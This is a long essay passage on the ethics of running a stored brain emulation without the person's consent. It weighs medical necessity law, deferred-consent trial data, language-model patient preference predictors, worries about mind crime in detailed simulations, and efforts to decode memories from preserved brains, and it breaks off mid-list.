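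A patient under anaesthetic resembles Marta more than a stroke patient does, because somebody can wake her. Surgeons sometimes find an unexpected second condition during an operation. Some courts have followed the rule in the Florida case of *Chambers v. Nottebaum* (1957) that the surgeon may extend the operation if the condition would endanger the patient's life or health. Lord Goff left the question open. If the condition can safely wait, the natural course is to finish the agreed operation and ask the patient when she wakes. But she agreed to the anaesthetic expecting to wake up, so waking her does nothing she hasn't already accepted, whereas Marta may not have expected to be woken.

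### Three reasons not to wait

There could be occasions when a custodian can't leave things as they are. The easiest case is a failing storage medium. Suppose the trust's engineers find errors spreading across the disks and expect to lose the file within a month. They have to act and can't ask Marta, and a reasonable person acting for her would copy the file to new disks. Copying the file doesn't run it, so it gives Marta no experiences, and the engineers can check the new file against the old one bit by bit without running either. If she had objected to anyone keeping duplicates, they could erase the old disks after checking the new ones.

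So this emergency doesn't justify a run, even though it threatens the whole file. A custodian also shouldn't use an emergency he caused as grounds for a run. If he kept only one copy, ignored warnings for years and then said he must run Marta now or lose her, he would be acting rather like the doctor who waits for a refusing patient to pass out.

The loss of hardware is harder to deal with. If only one machine can run files in Marta's format, and its owner plans to scrap it on Friday, copying her file will preserve it, but nobody will be able to run it. The trust should first find out whether the loss is final. If it preserves the machine's designs, later engineers might rebuild the machine or write software that imitates it, as people do for old games consoles, and the trust can keep the file until then.

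Even if the loss is final, the trust has to consider what Marta would gain by saying yes. Restoring her on a machine with four days left would give her only those four days, so running her makes sense only if starting now would let her continue beyond them. Perhaps the owner would keep the machine going for a living occupant but not for a file, or perhaps newer machines can take over a running mind but can't load an old snapshot. In either case, doing nothing would end her chance of another life.

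Here Lord Goff's test comes closest to permitting a run. The trust has to choose, it has no other way of asking Marta, and she left no refusal. His rule about patients who will soon wake suggests that the trust should only ask her now, and leave everything that can wait until she has answered. But the test also requires a run to be in her best interests, which here depends heavily on whether she would rather wake than be lost. If she would have dreaded waking, scrapping the machine does her no harm. So the trust must choose by Friday, using whatever evidence of her wishes it can collect.

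Other people's needs could also be urgent. Suppose Marta was a reactor engineer, and after a catastrophe a few thousand survivors are living beside a damaged plant that nobody alive understands. They want to wake her because she could tell them how to make it safe. Their reason is serious, but the benefit goes to the survivors, and Lord Goff's principle covers only what people do for the person they are assisting.

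They might appeal instead to public necessity, which justified pulling down houses in the Great Fire without any benefit to the householder. If a stored mind were only property, running it might seem no worse. But Marta would wake inside a machine, among strangers who had woken her because they wanted something, whereas the householder lost a building. Lord Griffiths did say in *Re F* that necessity and the public interest were "inextricably interrelated" justifications, but he meant the public interest in seeing that people who can't consent receive care. That interest doesn't give the public a claim on their services.

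Many people would still think that a short unwanted run is justified if it could save several thousand lives. They may be right. Their argument, like arguments about conscription, is about how much one person must bear for others, and it would apply even if the survivors knew that Marta objected. It is also hard to limit, because someone will say that the same lives justify keeping her awake after she asks to stop, or restarting her from the snapshot until she agrees to help. Before waking her, the survivors should at least look for manuals and for a stored engineer who left permission.

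### Research on people who cannot be asked

The first runs of human minds would be experiments as well as attempts to help someone, so the rules for emergency research may fit them better than those for ordinary emergency care. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) created what it called a "narrow exception" to the consent requirement. The current text, in the eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, allows an ethics board to approve such a study only if an independent physician agrees and the board documents a long list of findings.

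The subjects must be in a life-threatening situation for which the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. Their condition must prevent them from consenting, and the intervention must be needed before researchers can feasibly get consent from a legal representative. Researchers must also have no reasonable way to identify the likely subjects in advance. The study must offer the subjects a prospect of direct benefit, supported by animal and other preclinical studies, and its risks must be reasonable. The study must also be impracticable without the waiver.

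Researchers must also consult the communities where the study will happen and publish their plans, and an independent committee monitors the data. While there is still time to treat the subject, the researchers must try to reach a representative, or failing that a relative, who can object. After enrolment, they must tell the subject as soon as they can that she is in a study and may leave it without penalty.

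A plan to run Marta would fail several of the conditions. Her file isn't in danger, and the trust has had decades to find a representative. The condition about identifying people in advance matters most. Nobody knows in advance who will have a cardiac arrest, but a storage company knows all its customers by name, so it can't later claim that asking them before the scan was impossible. The condition about direct benefit would also rule out waking Marta merely to learn how well emulation works, even if the knowledge might help people scanned after her.

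Some of the safeguards would carry over. The trust could consult living people who have signed up for storage, since they resemble Marta more than the general public does, and keep a register of those who refuse. In the review by Mahon and colleagues, 87 percent of the people who requested a bracelet to opt out of a cardiac arrest trial objected to all research under the American exception. A custodian who studied only the people he had already woken would easily miss a minority like that.

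*A Systematic Review Of The Food And Drug Administration's 'Exception From Informed Consent'* (Feldman, Hey and Kesselheim, 2018) covered all forty-one trials from the exception's first two decades. Researchers enrolled 96 percent of the 46,964 patients without consent, and fewer than 1 percent withdrew before the trial had measured its main outcome. The low withdrawal rate doesn't show that the other patients approved, because someone who is dead or still unconscious can't withdraw, and many emergency treatments are mostly over by the time the patient wakes.

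### How many patients later say no

Data from deferred-consent trials give a better idea of how often people object. In these trials, researchers enrol the patient first and ask the patient or a representative for consent later. Faris, Dewar and colleagues report in *Protocol for Deferral of Consent in Acute Stroke Trials* that researchers in Canada and Europe increasingly use this method for stroke trials, but that the United States doesn't permit it. Whether consent given afterwards can justify what was done before it is a separate philosophical question.

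*Consent-Related Outcomes in the Alteplase Compared to Tenecteplase Trial* (Shamy, Dewar and colleagues, 2024) reports on a Canadian comparison of two stroke drugs that enrolled 1,537 people before asking for consent. Later, 95 percent agreed to stay in. Refusal was about as rare in a trial involving extremely premature babies. *Alternative consent methods used in the multinational, pragmatic, randomised clinical trial SafeBoosC-III* reports 18 refusals among the parents of 504 infants, or 4 percent. Of 1,082 parents asked beforehand, only three later withdrew. The paper calls it an ethical problem that parents had to learn their child had been enrolled in research they didn't approve of.

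Refusals were far more common in a Dutch and Italian trial that compared oxygen levels for patients on ventilators. *Perspectives of ICU Patients on Deferred Consent* (van der Wal, Grim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the trial kept 664 patients and excluded another 125, or 16 percent of the total, because they or their representatives declined. The rate among patients enrolled by deferral must have been higher, because some of the 664 had consented beforehand. The way consent is sought may greatly affect how many people refuse. *Informed consent in critically ill adults participating to a randomized trial* compares studies of severely ill patients and found refusal rates from 0.5 percent, where researchers often had only to tell relatives that they could object, to 23.2 percent in a French trial on prolonged seizures.

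Surveys of opinion vary even more. In the review by Mahon and colleagues, between 61 and 100 percent of past participants and their surrogates found deferred consent acceptable, except in one stroke trial. *Deferral of Consent in Acute Stroke Trials* reports on a trial called ESCAPE, which randomly assigned patients to standard care or to thrombectomy, the mechanical removal of a clot. Of the 33 people who answered the first survey, 93 percent disagreed with the trial's use of deferred consent, and 91 percent of those who answered again at ninety days still did. The sample is small, and only about half of the respondents understood that chance decided who got the procedure. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the high risk of the treatment explains the opposition. If they are right, a custodian should expect more objections to the first runs of human minds than to a comparison of two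 familiar drugs.

People can accept deferred consent without preferring it. According to *Deferred Consent in an Acute Stroke Trial*, 92 percent of 89 patients or their proxies agreed with deferral in a trial on bleeding around the brain, but only 35 percent would have preferred it. Their views also depend on how things turned out. Mahon and colleagues found that people who had recovered well tended to be more accepting than those who hadn't, and that good news about a trial's results made participants happier with their enrolment.

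The people best placed to object are often missing from the surveys. In some of these trials up to 60 percent of patients die, many before anyone has asked them. The Dutch survey went only to patients who had eventually consented, so it left out the 125 who refused. Of the 197 who replied, 61 percent were content with the procedure and only one was not, but 59 percent hadn't known they were in the trial.

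All these patients were going to receive medical care anyway. Those who refused were refusing to take part in research, and the researchers could stop the study treatment or exclude their data. A custodian could stop running Marta if she objected, but that would be too late if she objected to being run at all. Two respondents to the Dutch survey also said they had felt forced to consent because the study had already begun. Marta could feel the same pressure if she woke to hear that her new life had started and that she need only agree to keep it.

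## Predicting the answer with a model of the person

If the trust finds no directive and faces no deadline, it can try to work out what Marta would have said. Hospitals ask patients' relatives to do this every day, a practice called substituted judgment.

The trust could build a proxy model of Marta from surviving documents outside her file, such as emails, medical notes and bank records. The model would have to predict her answers to both the restoration question and the waking question.

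### How well relatives guess

People who knew Marta could be asked what she would want, so a proxy model is worth building only if it would predict her answer better than they would. To test how well relatives predict, researchers ask people who can still decide for themselves which treatment they would choose for a described illness, and separately ask their relatives to guess their answers. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites a systematic review in which relatives were wrong about a third of the time. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) puts relatives' accuracy only slightly above chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) mentions a study on whether patients would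 agree to take part in research, in which relatives were right in only a little over half of cases. Whether to take part in research is closer to Marta's question than a choice of treatment is, since few families have ever talked about it.

Marta's relatives would start from a worse position than these, because they last spoke to her forty years ago and can't remember her discussing revival. She is easier to predict than a hospital patient in one respect, because her preferences haven't changed since the scan. According to a review that *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites, about 30 percent of patients change their end-of-life preferences in ways that nobody could have predicted. But Marta may not have had a preference about revival, and might form one only when she hears the offer.

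### From a survey to a model of one person

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would replace some of the guesswork with statistics. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, a large survey would ask people about their age, religion, education, attitudes and experience of illness, and which treatments they would want in various hypothetical situations. When a patient couldn't decide for herself, a statistical model would estimate her most likely choice from the answers of similar people. Rid and Wendler left open how much authority the estimate should have. Doctors and relatives might only discuss it, or follow it unless a relative objected, or follow it unless they had a compelling reason to think it went against the patient's values.

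Most people seem to like the idea. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,169 people, of whom 78.9 percent would want doctors to use such a predictor if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2 percent opposed it.

Georg Starke and colleagues built the first version that uses machine learning and described it in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing to predict what each would want if they had a cardiac arrest. The predictions reached 70.6 percent accuracy. *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*, a news item from the Technical University of Munich, reports that the predictor did at least as well as the participants' relatives. That is a modest achievement, given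 relatives' limited accuracy, but the predictor did it without their personal knowledge of the participants.

The trust could run a similar survey among living people who have signed up for storage, asking them both the restoration question and the waking question. This would give a fair estimate of what women like Marta tend to want. Critics of Rid and Wendler object that this kind of prediction doesn't respect the individual patient, because it ignores her own values and reasons. The prediction would also be wrong if Marta's answer depended on something most women of her age and background don't share.

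Earp and colleagues proposed their Personalized Patient Preference Predictor in 2024 to meet this objection. It would be a large language model fine-tuned on one person's records, which means that engineers would take an existing model and train it further on this smaller set of texts. The model would keep its general command of language, but its output would become more like those texts. The records might include emails, blog posts, health records, transcripts of conversations with doctors, and purchasing and browsing histories. Engineers could give medical records more weight than shopping records by training the model on them more times. People who are still well could also answer questionnaires, or play games that make them trade one good thing for another and so reveal values they can't easily put into words.

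Earp and colleagues want the model to predict the patient's choice and also to estimate how certain she would be, how strongly she would care, and how she would want other people to decide for her. The trust could use all of these estimates. For example, if Marta would have cared little either way about a ten-minute run, the trust could worry less about getting her answer wrong than if she would have found the idea horrifying.

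### Tests against real people

Several research groups have tested whether a language model can answer as a particular person would. None of them asked about being restored, but their results give some idea of what the method can do.

In 2024, Park and colleagues built models of about 1,000 people from material that included two-hour interviews, and had the models answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers used each participant's own consistency as the standard. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the models reproduced participants' answers 86 percent as well as the participants did themselves, though other accounts put the figure at 85. The share of answers the models got right was therefore lower than 86 percent. In Twin-2K-500, a dataset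 with more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 people, the models were right 71.7 percent of the time, about 88 percent of the rate at which participants matched their own earlier answers.

These are respectable scores, but Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, show that a model can earn them while knowing very little about anyone. Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 100 and the average rating is 70. A model that predicts 70 for everybody will be fairly close for most people. If Marta's rating is 40, what makes her different is the gap of 30 points below the average, and a model of her is worth having only if it can predict that gap. So Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average from every human answer and every prediction, and compared what was left:

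answer = average answer to the question + the person's deviation from it

Across four public datasets, the models' predictions accounted for 1.8 to 10.8 percent of the variation in people's deviations. Predicting the average answer for everyone scored better than the model in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

Ahn and colleagues found that 61.2 percent of the variation in deviations was stable, so careless answers and changing moods don't explain most of it. They could measure this because Twin-2K-500 participants answered some of the questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions, and little of it came from some people giving higher answers in general. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, whereas a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent.

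Fuller records helped only a little. In one dataset, the share of variation that the model explained rose from 0.10 percent with no description of the person to 2.19 percent with demographic facts and 4.44 percent with a full record of earlier surveys. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better. Both fine-tuned models that Ahn and colleagues examined recovered less of the question-specific part than the same models did without fine-tuning. This is a bad sign for Earp and colleagues' design but not a direct test of it, because the tuning used many people's survey answers rather than one person's letters.

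The results were much better on questions about which policies the participants themselves supported. The question-specific part that the model recovered made up 13.4 percent of the variation on these questions, compared with 0.4 percent on most of the others. Ahn and colleagues couldn't tell whether the records lacked relevant information on the other questions or the model failed to use it. This matters considerably to the trust, because a better model would help only if the records contain the relevant information.

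In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models people's Facebook posts, which are closer to what the trust might have, and asked each model to fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as the person who wrote them. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and adding more posts did not steadily reduce the error. The models did best with people near the middle of each scale. For people with very high or very low scores, the predictions often stayed close to the middle, or were good at one end of the scale and bad at the other. All four models, including GPT-4, are old by now, and newer ones may do better. But people who object to being run are probably unusual among those who paid for storage, so a model that favours typical answers would tend to miss the people the trust most needs to identify.

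The most favourable result comes from a very small study. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), fifteen people trained an AI agent to represent them in advance care planning, which means deciding ahead of time what treatment they would want if they couldn't choose for themselves. Agreement between the participants and the agent was 86.7 percent. People who have just trained a proxy may be inclined to agree with it, so this figure is hard to compare with the others. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes plans to extend the prototype, partly for people ageing alone. Marta could have used one before her scan, but she can't help the trust train one now.

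### What an accuracy of 80 percent would mean

Suppose the trust holds a thousand stored minds without directives, and 20 percent of them would refuse restoration. Suppose also that its predictor is right 80 percent of the time, both for those who would refuse and for those who would accept. That accuracy is optimistic, given the tests above.

Of the 200 people who would refuse, the predictor identifies 160 and misses 40. Of the 800 who would accept, it gets 640 right and wrongly marks 160 as refusing. It therefore predicts 320 refusals, and only half of them are real:

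(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

It predicts 680 acceptances, and 40 of them, or about 6 percent, are wrong. Predicted refusals are much less reliable than predicted acceptances because four times as many people would accept as refuse, so even a small rate of error among them produces a lot of false refusals. Other assumptions give quite different results:

| Share who would refuse | Predictor's accuracy in both groups | Predicted refusals that are right | Predicted acceptances that are wrong |
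|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 70% | 37% | 9.7% |
| 20% | 80% | 50% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 90% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

Nobody knows what share of stored people would refuse, and the share would differ for the waking question. A survey of living customers could give a rough figure. Without that figure, the trust can't judge how much confidence to place in a prediction about Marta, even if it has tested the predictor carefully.

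Anyone using such a predictor also needs to know its accuracy separately for people who would accept and people who would refuse. If 20 percent would refuse, a rule that predicts acceptance for everyone is right 80 percent of the time but identifies no refusals. A predictor that leans towards the more common answer might be right about 87.5 percent of those who would accept and only 50 percent of those who would refuse. Its overall accuracy is still 80 percent, but among 1,000 people, 100 of its 800 predicted acceptances would be wrong. That is 12.5 percent, compared with about 6 percent for a predictor that is 80 percent accurate in both groups.

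Accuracy may also vary with how well a person's life is documented. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. A woman who wrote long emails to her sister would get a better predictor than one who shared her views only in conversation.

If the trust acted on these predictions, it would hear from the 40 people it restored against their wishes, but not from the 160 who would have said yes, because they would still be in storage. Its records would show that about 94 percent of restorations were welcome, and would contain no evidence that half its predicted refusals were wrong.

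### Whether the predictor is any use

Earp and colleagues' proposal drew fifteen responses in the *American Journal of Bioethics* and more elsewhere, and they answered their critics at length in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). Some critics had doubted that language models were accurate enough, or pointed out that small changes in a question's wording, such as its politeness, can change a model's answer. Earp and colleagues concede that these are real difficulties but see no reason why engineers couldn't overcome them. They cite the interview-based models of Park and colleagues, and note that Starke, once one of the sceptics, later built a promising predictor himself. They want experiments to settle the matter.

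The hardest objection for experiments to settle is that nobody can check a prediction about a patient who can't be asked. She may have left no record. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, she can never say whether they were right. Even if she recovers, her answer then may not be the one she would have given before she fell ill. Earp and colleagues accept this, but point out that a husband's guess has the same problem. They propose comparing methods on competent people making hypothetical choices, and where possible on patients who were about to lose capacity.

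This is a good reply for hospitals, but it works less well for restoration, because a hypothetical question tests the predictor only if people can say in advance what they would want. Wilkinson and colleagues note that people often can't reliably foresee what they will want in circumstances they haven't been in, so a predictor trained and tested on their forecasts may reproduce their mistakes. Survivors of intensive care can at least tell researchers what it was like, but no living customer of the trust has woken as a stored mind.

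Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (P4 is short for the personalised predictor), makes a different objection. If the patient's records contain statements that bear on the decision, Marchegiani argues, her family should read those statements directly, because fine-tuning would strip away who she was talking to, when, and whether she was joking. If the records contain no such statements, the model will still produce a fluent answer, but the content will come from general patterns in its original training. Marchegiani imagines a model that has picked up a correlation between refusing life support and liking horror films and Chinese takeaway. Its prediction might be right for a patient who likes both, but it wouldn't be based on her values, and her family might not notice this because the model writes in her style.

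Marchegiani recommends a tool, the Patient Preference Retriever, that would search the patient's records for passages related to the decision, even if they used different words, and present them verbatim with their date and context. Her family and doctors would then interpret them. For the trust, this would be a more thorough version of the search for a directive. It could easily find a remark that a person would miss among forty thousand emails.

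The argument is convincing when the person made a clear statement or said nothing at all, but it is weaker for the cases in between, which are probably the most common. Marta may never have mentioned revival, but she may have written with relief when her mother's doctors stopped treatment, with fury about a surgeon who hadn't consulted her, and with enthusiasm about a holiday three months before she died. The search tool can find these passages, but somebody still has to judge from them whether she would want to be revived, and relatives aren't very good at that.

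Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a fairly simple statistical method, to the same records that the language model had used, and also let it learn from other participants' answers to the same question. It explained 15.35 percent of the variation in people's deviations in Twin-2K-500, compared with 5.28 percent for the language model. So the records contained faint clues that a statistical method could combine, provided it knew how other people with similar records had answered. Marchegiani would rightly object that this is inference from the population again, which the personalised predictor was supposed to replace. Whether that disqualifies the result depends on whether the trust wants evidence of what Marta would say or a substitute for her saying it.

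### Why a prediction is not consent

Funer and Hempeler answer this by citing the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient who signs a directive exercises her right to decide, much as someone who signs a contract takes on an obligation, but a prediction of what she would choose doesn't exercise that right.

Suppose a predictor that is never wrong predicts that Marta would agree to be restored. Restoring her without asking would give her what she would have chosen, but she would lose the chance to make the choice herself, bargain over the terms or ask for a week to think. Some people would hardly mind, but others care a great deal about who decides, even when they agree with the decision. Earp and colleagues agree with their critics on this point, and Funer and Hempeler quote them as accepting that respect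 for autonomy is "not simply reducible to mere preference satisfaction".

They all accept the usual ranking in medical ethics. A surrogate should follow the patient's expressed wishes if there are any, then wishes presumed from her values, and then her best interests. A prediction counts as a presumed wish, so even a good one can't replace Marta's present consent, though it can make acting without her consent more reasonable.

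A prediction could gain authority if the person adopted it. Earp and colleagues mention the suggestion that a predictor fill in a draft directive while the person can still correct it. Once she has read, edited and signed it, it is her directive, and how it was drafted hardly matters. She could also sign a clause telling her custodian to follow her proxy model on any question the directive doesn't cover. She would then be consenting in advance to whatever the model predicts, and the custodian would need to know that she understood how often it might be wrong. Marta did neither. Funer and Hempeler also describe a proposal to let an algorithm decide for patients who have no legal surrogate. That description fits Marta, but the proposal would leave the decision about her to a prediction that nobody is responsible for.

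### Permission to build the proxy

Building the model may itself need consent. Earp and colleagues (2024) would seek the patient's permission to use her records where possible, and her surrogate's otherwise. They would also honour requests to leave out material such as old social media posts. Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*, likewise list permission to use a person's information among the values that should govern such simulations. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, audited the public documents of 93 existing systems, most of them for commemorating or imitating dead people and pets, and found little information about consent or authority for 82 of the systems. The providers may have better rules that they don't publish.

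Marta gave the trust her brain scan to store but didn't give it her emails to analyse. Someone who objects to being run because they fear strangers searching their memories might hate a proxy model nearly as much. In the survey of 1,169 people, about one in seven opposed using even a population-based predictor. The trust can't find out whether Marta would have been among them by building a model of her, because she might have refused to let it build one.

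But reading a dead woman's letters is a much smaller intrusion than running her mind, and executors do it routinely, so the same difficulty doesn't arise again. The trust could start by searching the records her family is willing to share. If it has to go further, it could build a model that predicts only her answers to the two questions, without imitating her voice, and delete it afterwards. Shi and DiFranzo stress that permission to create an imitation doesn't settle who may control it later or what else they may use it for. They also point out that other people have a stake in the records. Here that includes Marta's sister, who wrote half of their correspondence.

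### The fidelity dilemma

A custodian who finds these predictions too unreliable will want a more exact model. Ferrario (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, already describes a "race" towards ever more personalised predictors. With stored minds, a more exact model brings back the problem the proxy was supposed to avoid.

A crude proxy can easily leave out the belief that decides the answer. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 people who work on preserving human beings for future revival. The respondents thought brain emulation was the revival method most likely to arrive first for people preserved today, but they disagreed about whether it could count as genuine revival. Given this disagreement, paying for storage doesn't show what Marta believed. She may have hoped that someone would one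 day repair her brain, and thought that an emulation of it would be a stranger with her memories. A proxy based on bank records showing that she paid the storage fee every year would probably still predict a yes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, described the opposite danger in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008). He imagines an AI that tries to predict the people around it as accurately as possible. Astronomers first described the planets' motions with cycles, and later predicted them far better by calculating step by step how the planets pull on one another. An AI that modelled a human being in the same way would have to account for everything she says, including what she says about being conscious. Yudkowsky argues that the most accurate model might be a simulation "detailed enough to be a person in its own right". It would say that it was conscious for much the same reasons as the original,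 though he doesn't claim that it would be the same person.

An AI might also go through millions of such models in search of the best one, discarding each as soon as it failed. Nick Bostrom later used the term "mind crime" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for wrongs done to conscious minds inside a computer system.

If a proxy of this kind is Marta, the trust has run her to find out whether it may run her. If it is someone else who believes she is Marta, the trust has created a new person without asking anyone, and will presumably delete her once she has answered. Efforts to make the prediction more reliable would make things worse. Earp and colleagues suggest putting the question to a model in many wordings and combining the results, which is sensible with a statistical tool. If the model is a person, however, this could mean waking her again for each wording.

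How serious the dilemma is depends on whether a model can predict one answer without reproducing the mind that would give it. For many answers it can. A woman who knows that oysters once made her husband ill can predict that he will refuse them without imagining his thoughts. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from records of earlier ones, with no physical model of the solar system. If Marta belonged to a church that forbade revival and had never broken its rules, we could predict her refusal very well from those facts alone.

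Ahn and colleagues' results support this. A person's earlier answer to a question, which is only a single mark on a scale, captured several times as much of what was distinctive about her later answer as a language model did with her survey records. A proxy can therefore predict one answer well without resembling the person in any other way, if its makers have evidence that bears closely on that answer. The trust needs a proxy that is accurate about whether Marta would want revival, and it doesn't need a faithful copy of her.

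Some answers, though, may depend on thinking that hasn't happened yet. Marta might hear the offer, ask whether her brother is alive, change her mind twice and then accept on a condition she had never thought of before. To predict that full answer, a model may have to reproduce her thinking closely. A simpler model could still estimate how likely she is to accept, but it couldn't predict the condition. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether an AI could reason abstractly about what such a model would do without running it. Yudkowsky doubts that abstraction would rule out consciousness, because a computation that leaves out some details of a person might still be conscious.

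Yudkowsky wants a test, which he calls a nonperson predicate, that can certify a model as definitely not a person. The test may fail to clear many harmless programs, but it must never clear a person. To be useful for prediction, it must also clear some fairly complex models of human beings. Bogdan Butnaru, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, added that the test mustn't itself commit mind crime while examining a model. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no such test, except trivial ones.

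The trivial models may be enough for the trust. A ridge regression multiplies some facts about Marta by fixed weights and adds them up, and it is hard to see how a person could exist in that calculation. It also did better than the language model in Ahn and colleagues' comparison, although it had the advantage of using other people's answers. So the trust could begin with the simplest method that uses its evidence well, and would need a good reason to build anything more lifelike. The regression still captured only about a quarter of the stable part of people's deviations, and the records may not contain the rest. If Marta had a settled view that she never wrote down or acted on, the only remaining trace of it is in her stored mind.

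## Reading the stored mind or running only part of it

If the only trace of Marta's answer is in her file, the trust can look for it there without fully waking her. The most cautious method is to study the file without running it. The trust could also run only a few functions, such as memory or language, or run the whole mind with pain, fear or self-awareness turned down. Running more of her may give a better answer, but it also comes closer to doing what someone who objects to being run has refused.

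### Reading without running

To read a memory from a brain's wiring, a technician would need an accurate map of the connections between neurons and an estimate of each connection's strength. Microscope images can help with the estimates. *The Memory Decoding Challenge*, a newsletter article on brain preservation by Zeleznikow-Johnston, describes 2020 research that found that a connection's strength rises in proportion to its size. The technician would also have to know which part of the brain to search, and what a given pattern of strong and weak connections represents in that particular brain.

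Nobody knows this code. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) compares the problem with genetics, where biologists know which building block of a protein each three-letter group of DNA stands for. Neuroscientists agree that connections between neurons are crucial to memory, but they have not agreed on which features of those connections, if any, work like the three-letter groups.

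The Aspirational Neuroscience community offers 100,000 dollars to the first team to get past this by decoding a "non-trivial" memory from a static map of connections. Its founder, Ken Hayworth, is also president of the Brain Preservation Foundation. Brain Preservation Foundation (2019) hoped the prize would lead neuroscientists to see a preserved brain as a "time capsule" for the science of the twenty-second century. A team could win by examining a dead zebra finch's brain to work out the song that particular bird had composed, or a dead rat's brain to work out its route through a maze.

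In November 2025 the organisers gave four papers 25,000 dollars each for progress towards this. Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) reported the next month that the main prize was still open, and expressed hope that someone would manage it within a few years. Experts on a panel at the same event, recorded in the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 227 Decoding Memories* (2025), had many doubts. One guessed that even with a complete map of a mouse's brain, researchers would struggle to read any memory from it. He thought fly research had gone better partly because a fly's senses are so close to its brain, giving researchers a short path from the wiring to behaviour. The panel also discussed how imaging errors and ordinary differences between individuals can hide the difference a memory makes.

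A finch's song is much easier to decode than Marta's opinion of revival because the bird produces its song with muscles. A technician can start from the neurons that control those muscles, work backwards, and check the result against a recording. For Marta's opinion, the technician has no such starting point and no recording to check against.

Researchers aren't sure what a memory should look like in the wiring. One of the papers that won an earlier award found stronger connections among neurons that stored the same fear memory in the amygdala, a region important for fear. *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025) examined the hippocampus after mice had learned an association, and found that the neurons active during learning were not much more likely to connect with each other than with other neurons. Both findings can be true, but a technician who searched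 every region for tightly linked groups of neurons might find some memories and miss others.

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists, fewer than one in ten of those they invited. Of those who answered, 45.6 percent agreed that a static snapshot of a brain, detailed down to the biomolecules, would in principle let someone read at least one specific memory, and 32.1 percent disagreed. The median estimate was a 41 percent chance that a brain preserved by a good current method would hold enough information to decode some memories. But the estimates clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent, so few were close to the median.

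Marta's file must contain enough information to reproduce her mind, or nobody could run it. The trust's difficulty is extracting that information without running the file. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked what a reader might need besides the snapshot, 46.5 percent of respondents chose recordings of changing brain activity, and 43 percent chose facts about the animal's experiences and mental states. Marta's letters could supply some facts of that kind. *Reading specific memories from human neurons before and after sleep* (2025) illustrates the use of recordings. Researchers recorded neurons in living people as they watched an audiovisual episode once, and, knowing what each person had watched, trained an AI model on the recordings to decode specific memories. The trust has no recordings of Marta's neurons and could make them only by running her.

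Suppose a future technician succeeds anyway and finds Marta's memory of telling her sister, a month before the scan, that nobody should ever wake her. This would be much like finding a lost letter, because Marta told someone her decision, though memories are less reliable than letters. A leaning that Marta had never put into words would only be evidence, like a proxy model's prediction.

Reading a stored mind without running it would offend someone who feared having her memories searched, though not someone who only dreaded being awake in a machine. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, warn that outsiders could access an emulated person's memories and mental states comparatively easily. The search would be hard to keep narrow, because a technician can't tell which memories concern revival until she has read many that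 don't. She might have to read Marta's memories of her marriage to find out what Marta thought about being woken.

### Running isolated functions

Reading a stored mind may require running part of it. Carboncopies Foundation lists among the prize's unsettled questions whether decoding a memory requires reconstructing the brain's own decoder, the circuit that normally uses that memory. A pattern of connections may have meaning only through its effect on other neurons, as the groove in a vinyl record means little without a player. If so, the technician has to simulate those other neurons and observe their activity, which is a partial run.

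Philip Shiu and colleagues did something similar with a fruit fly. They built a model from the fly's wiring, activated its sugar-sensing neurons, and watched activity spread to the neurons that extend the proboscis. According to Zeleznikow-Johnston, experiments confirmed over 90 percent of their predictions about which neurons would respond. The model treated each neuron as a simple unit that added up its inputs. The behavior they simulated was also an instinct that all fruit flies share, so the results revealed nothing about that fly's own past.

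The trust could feed the word "revival" into a simulation of Marta's language circuits and record whether the activity spread towards circuits involved in dread or in longing. It's hard to believe that running a few circuits for half a second would make anybody suffer. But the test would only measure a reaction, which may differ from what she wants, just as many people flinch at the word "surgery" and still want the operation.

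To get something closer to an answer, the trust would have to join more functions together. Rothblatt worked out an order for doing this with mindclones:

1. Developers build the ability to reason, including about morals, without any self-awareness, and run simulations until it matches the original person's reasoning.
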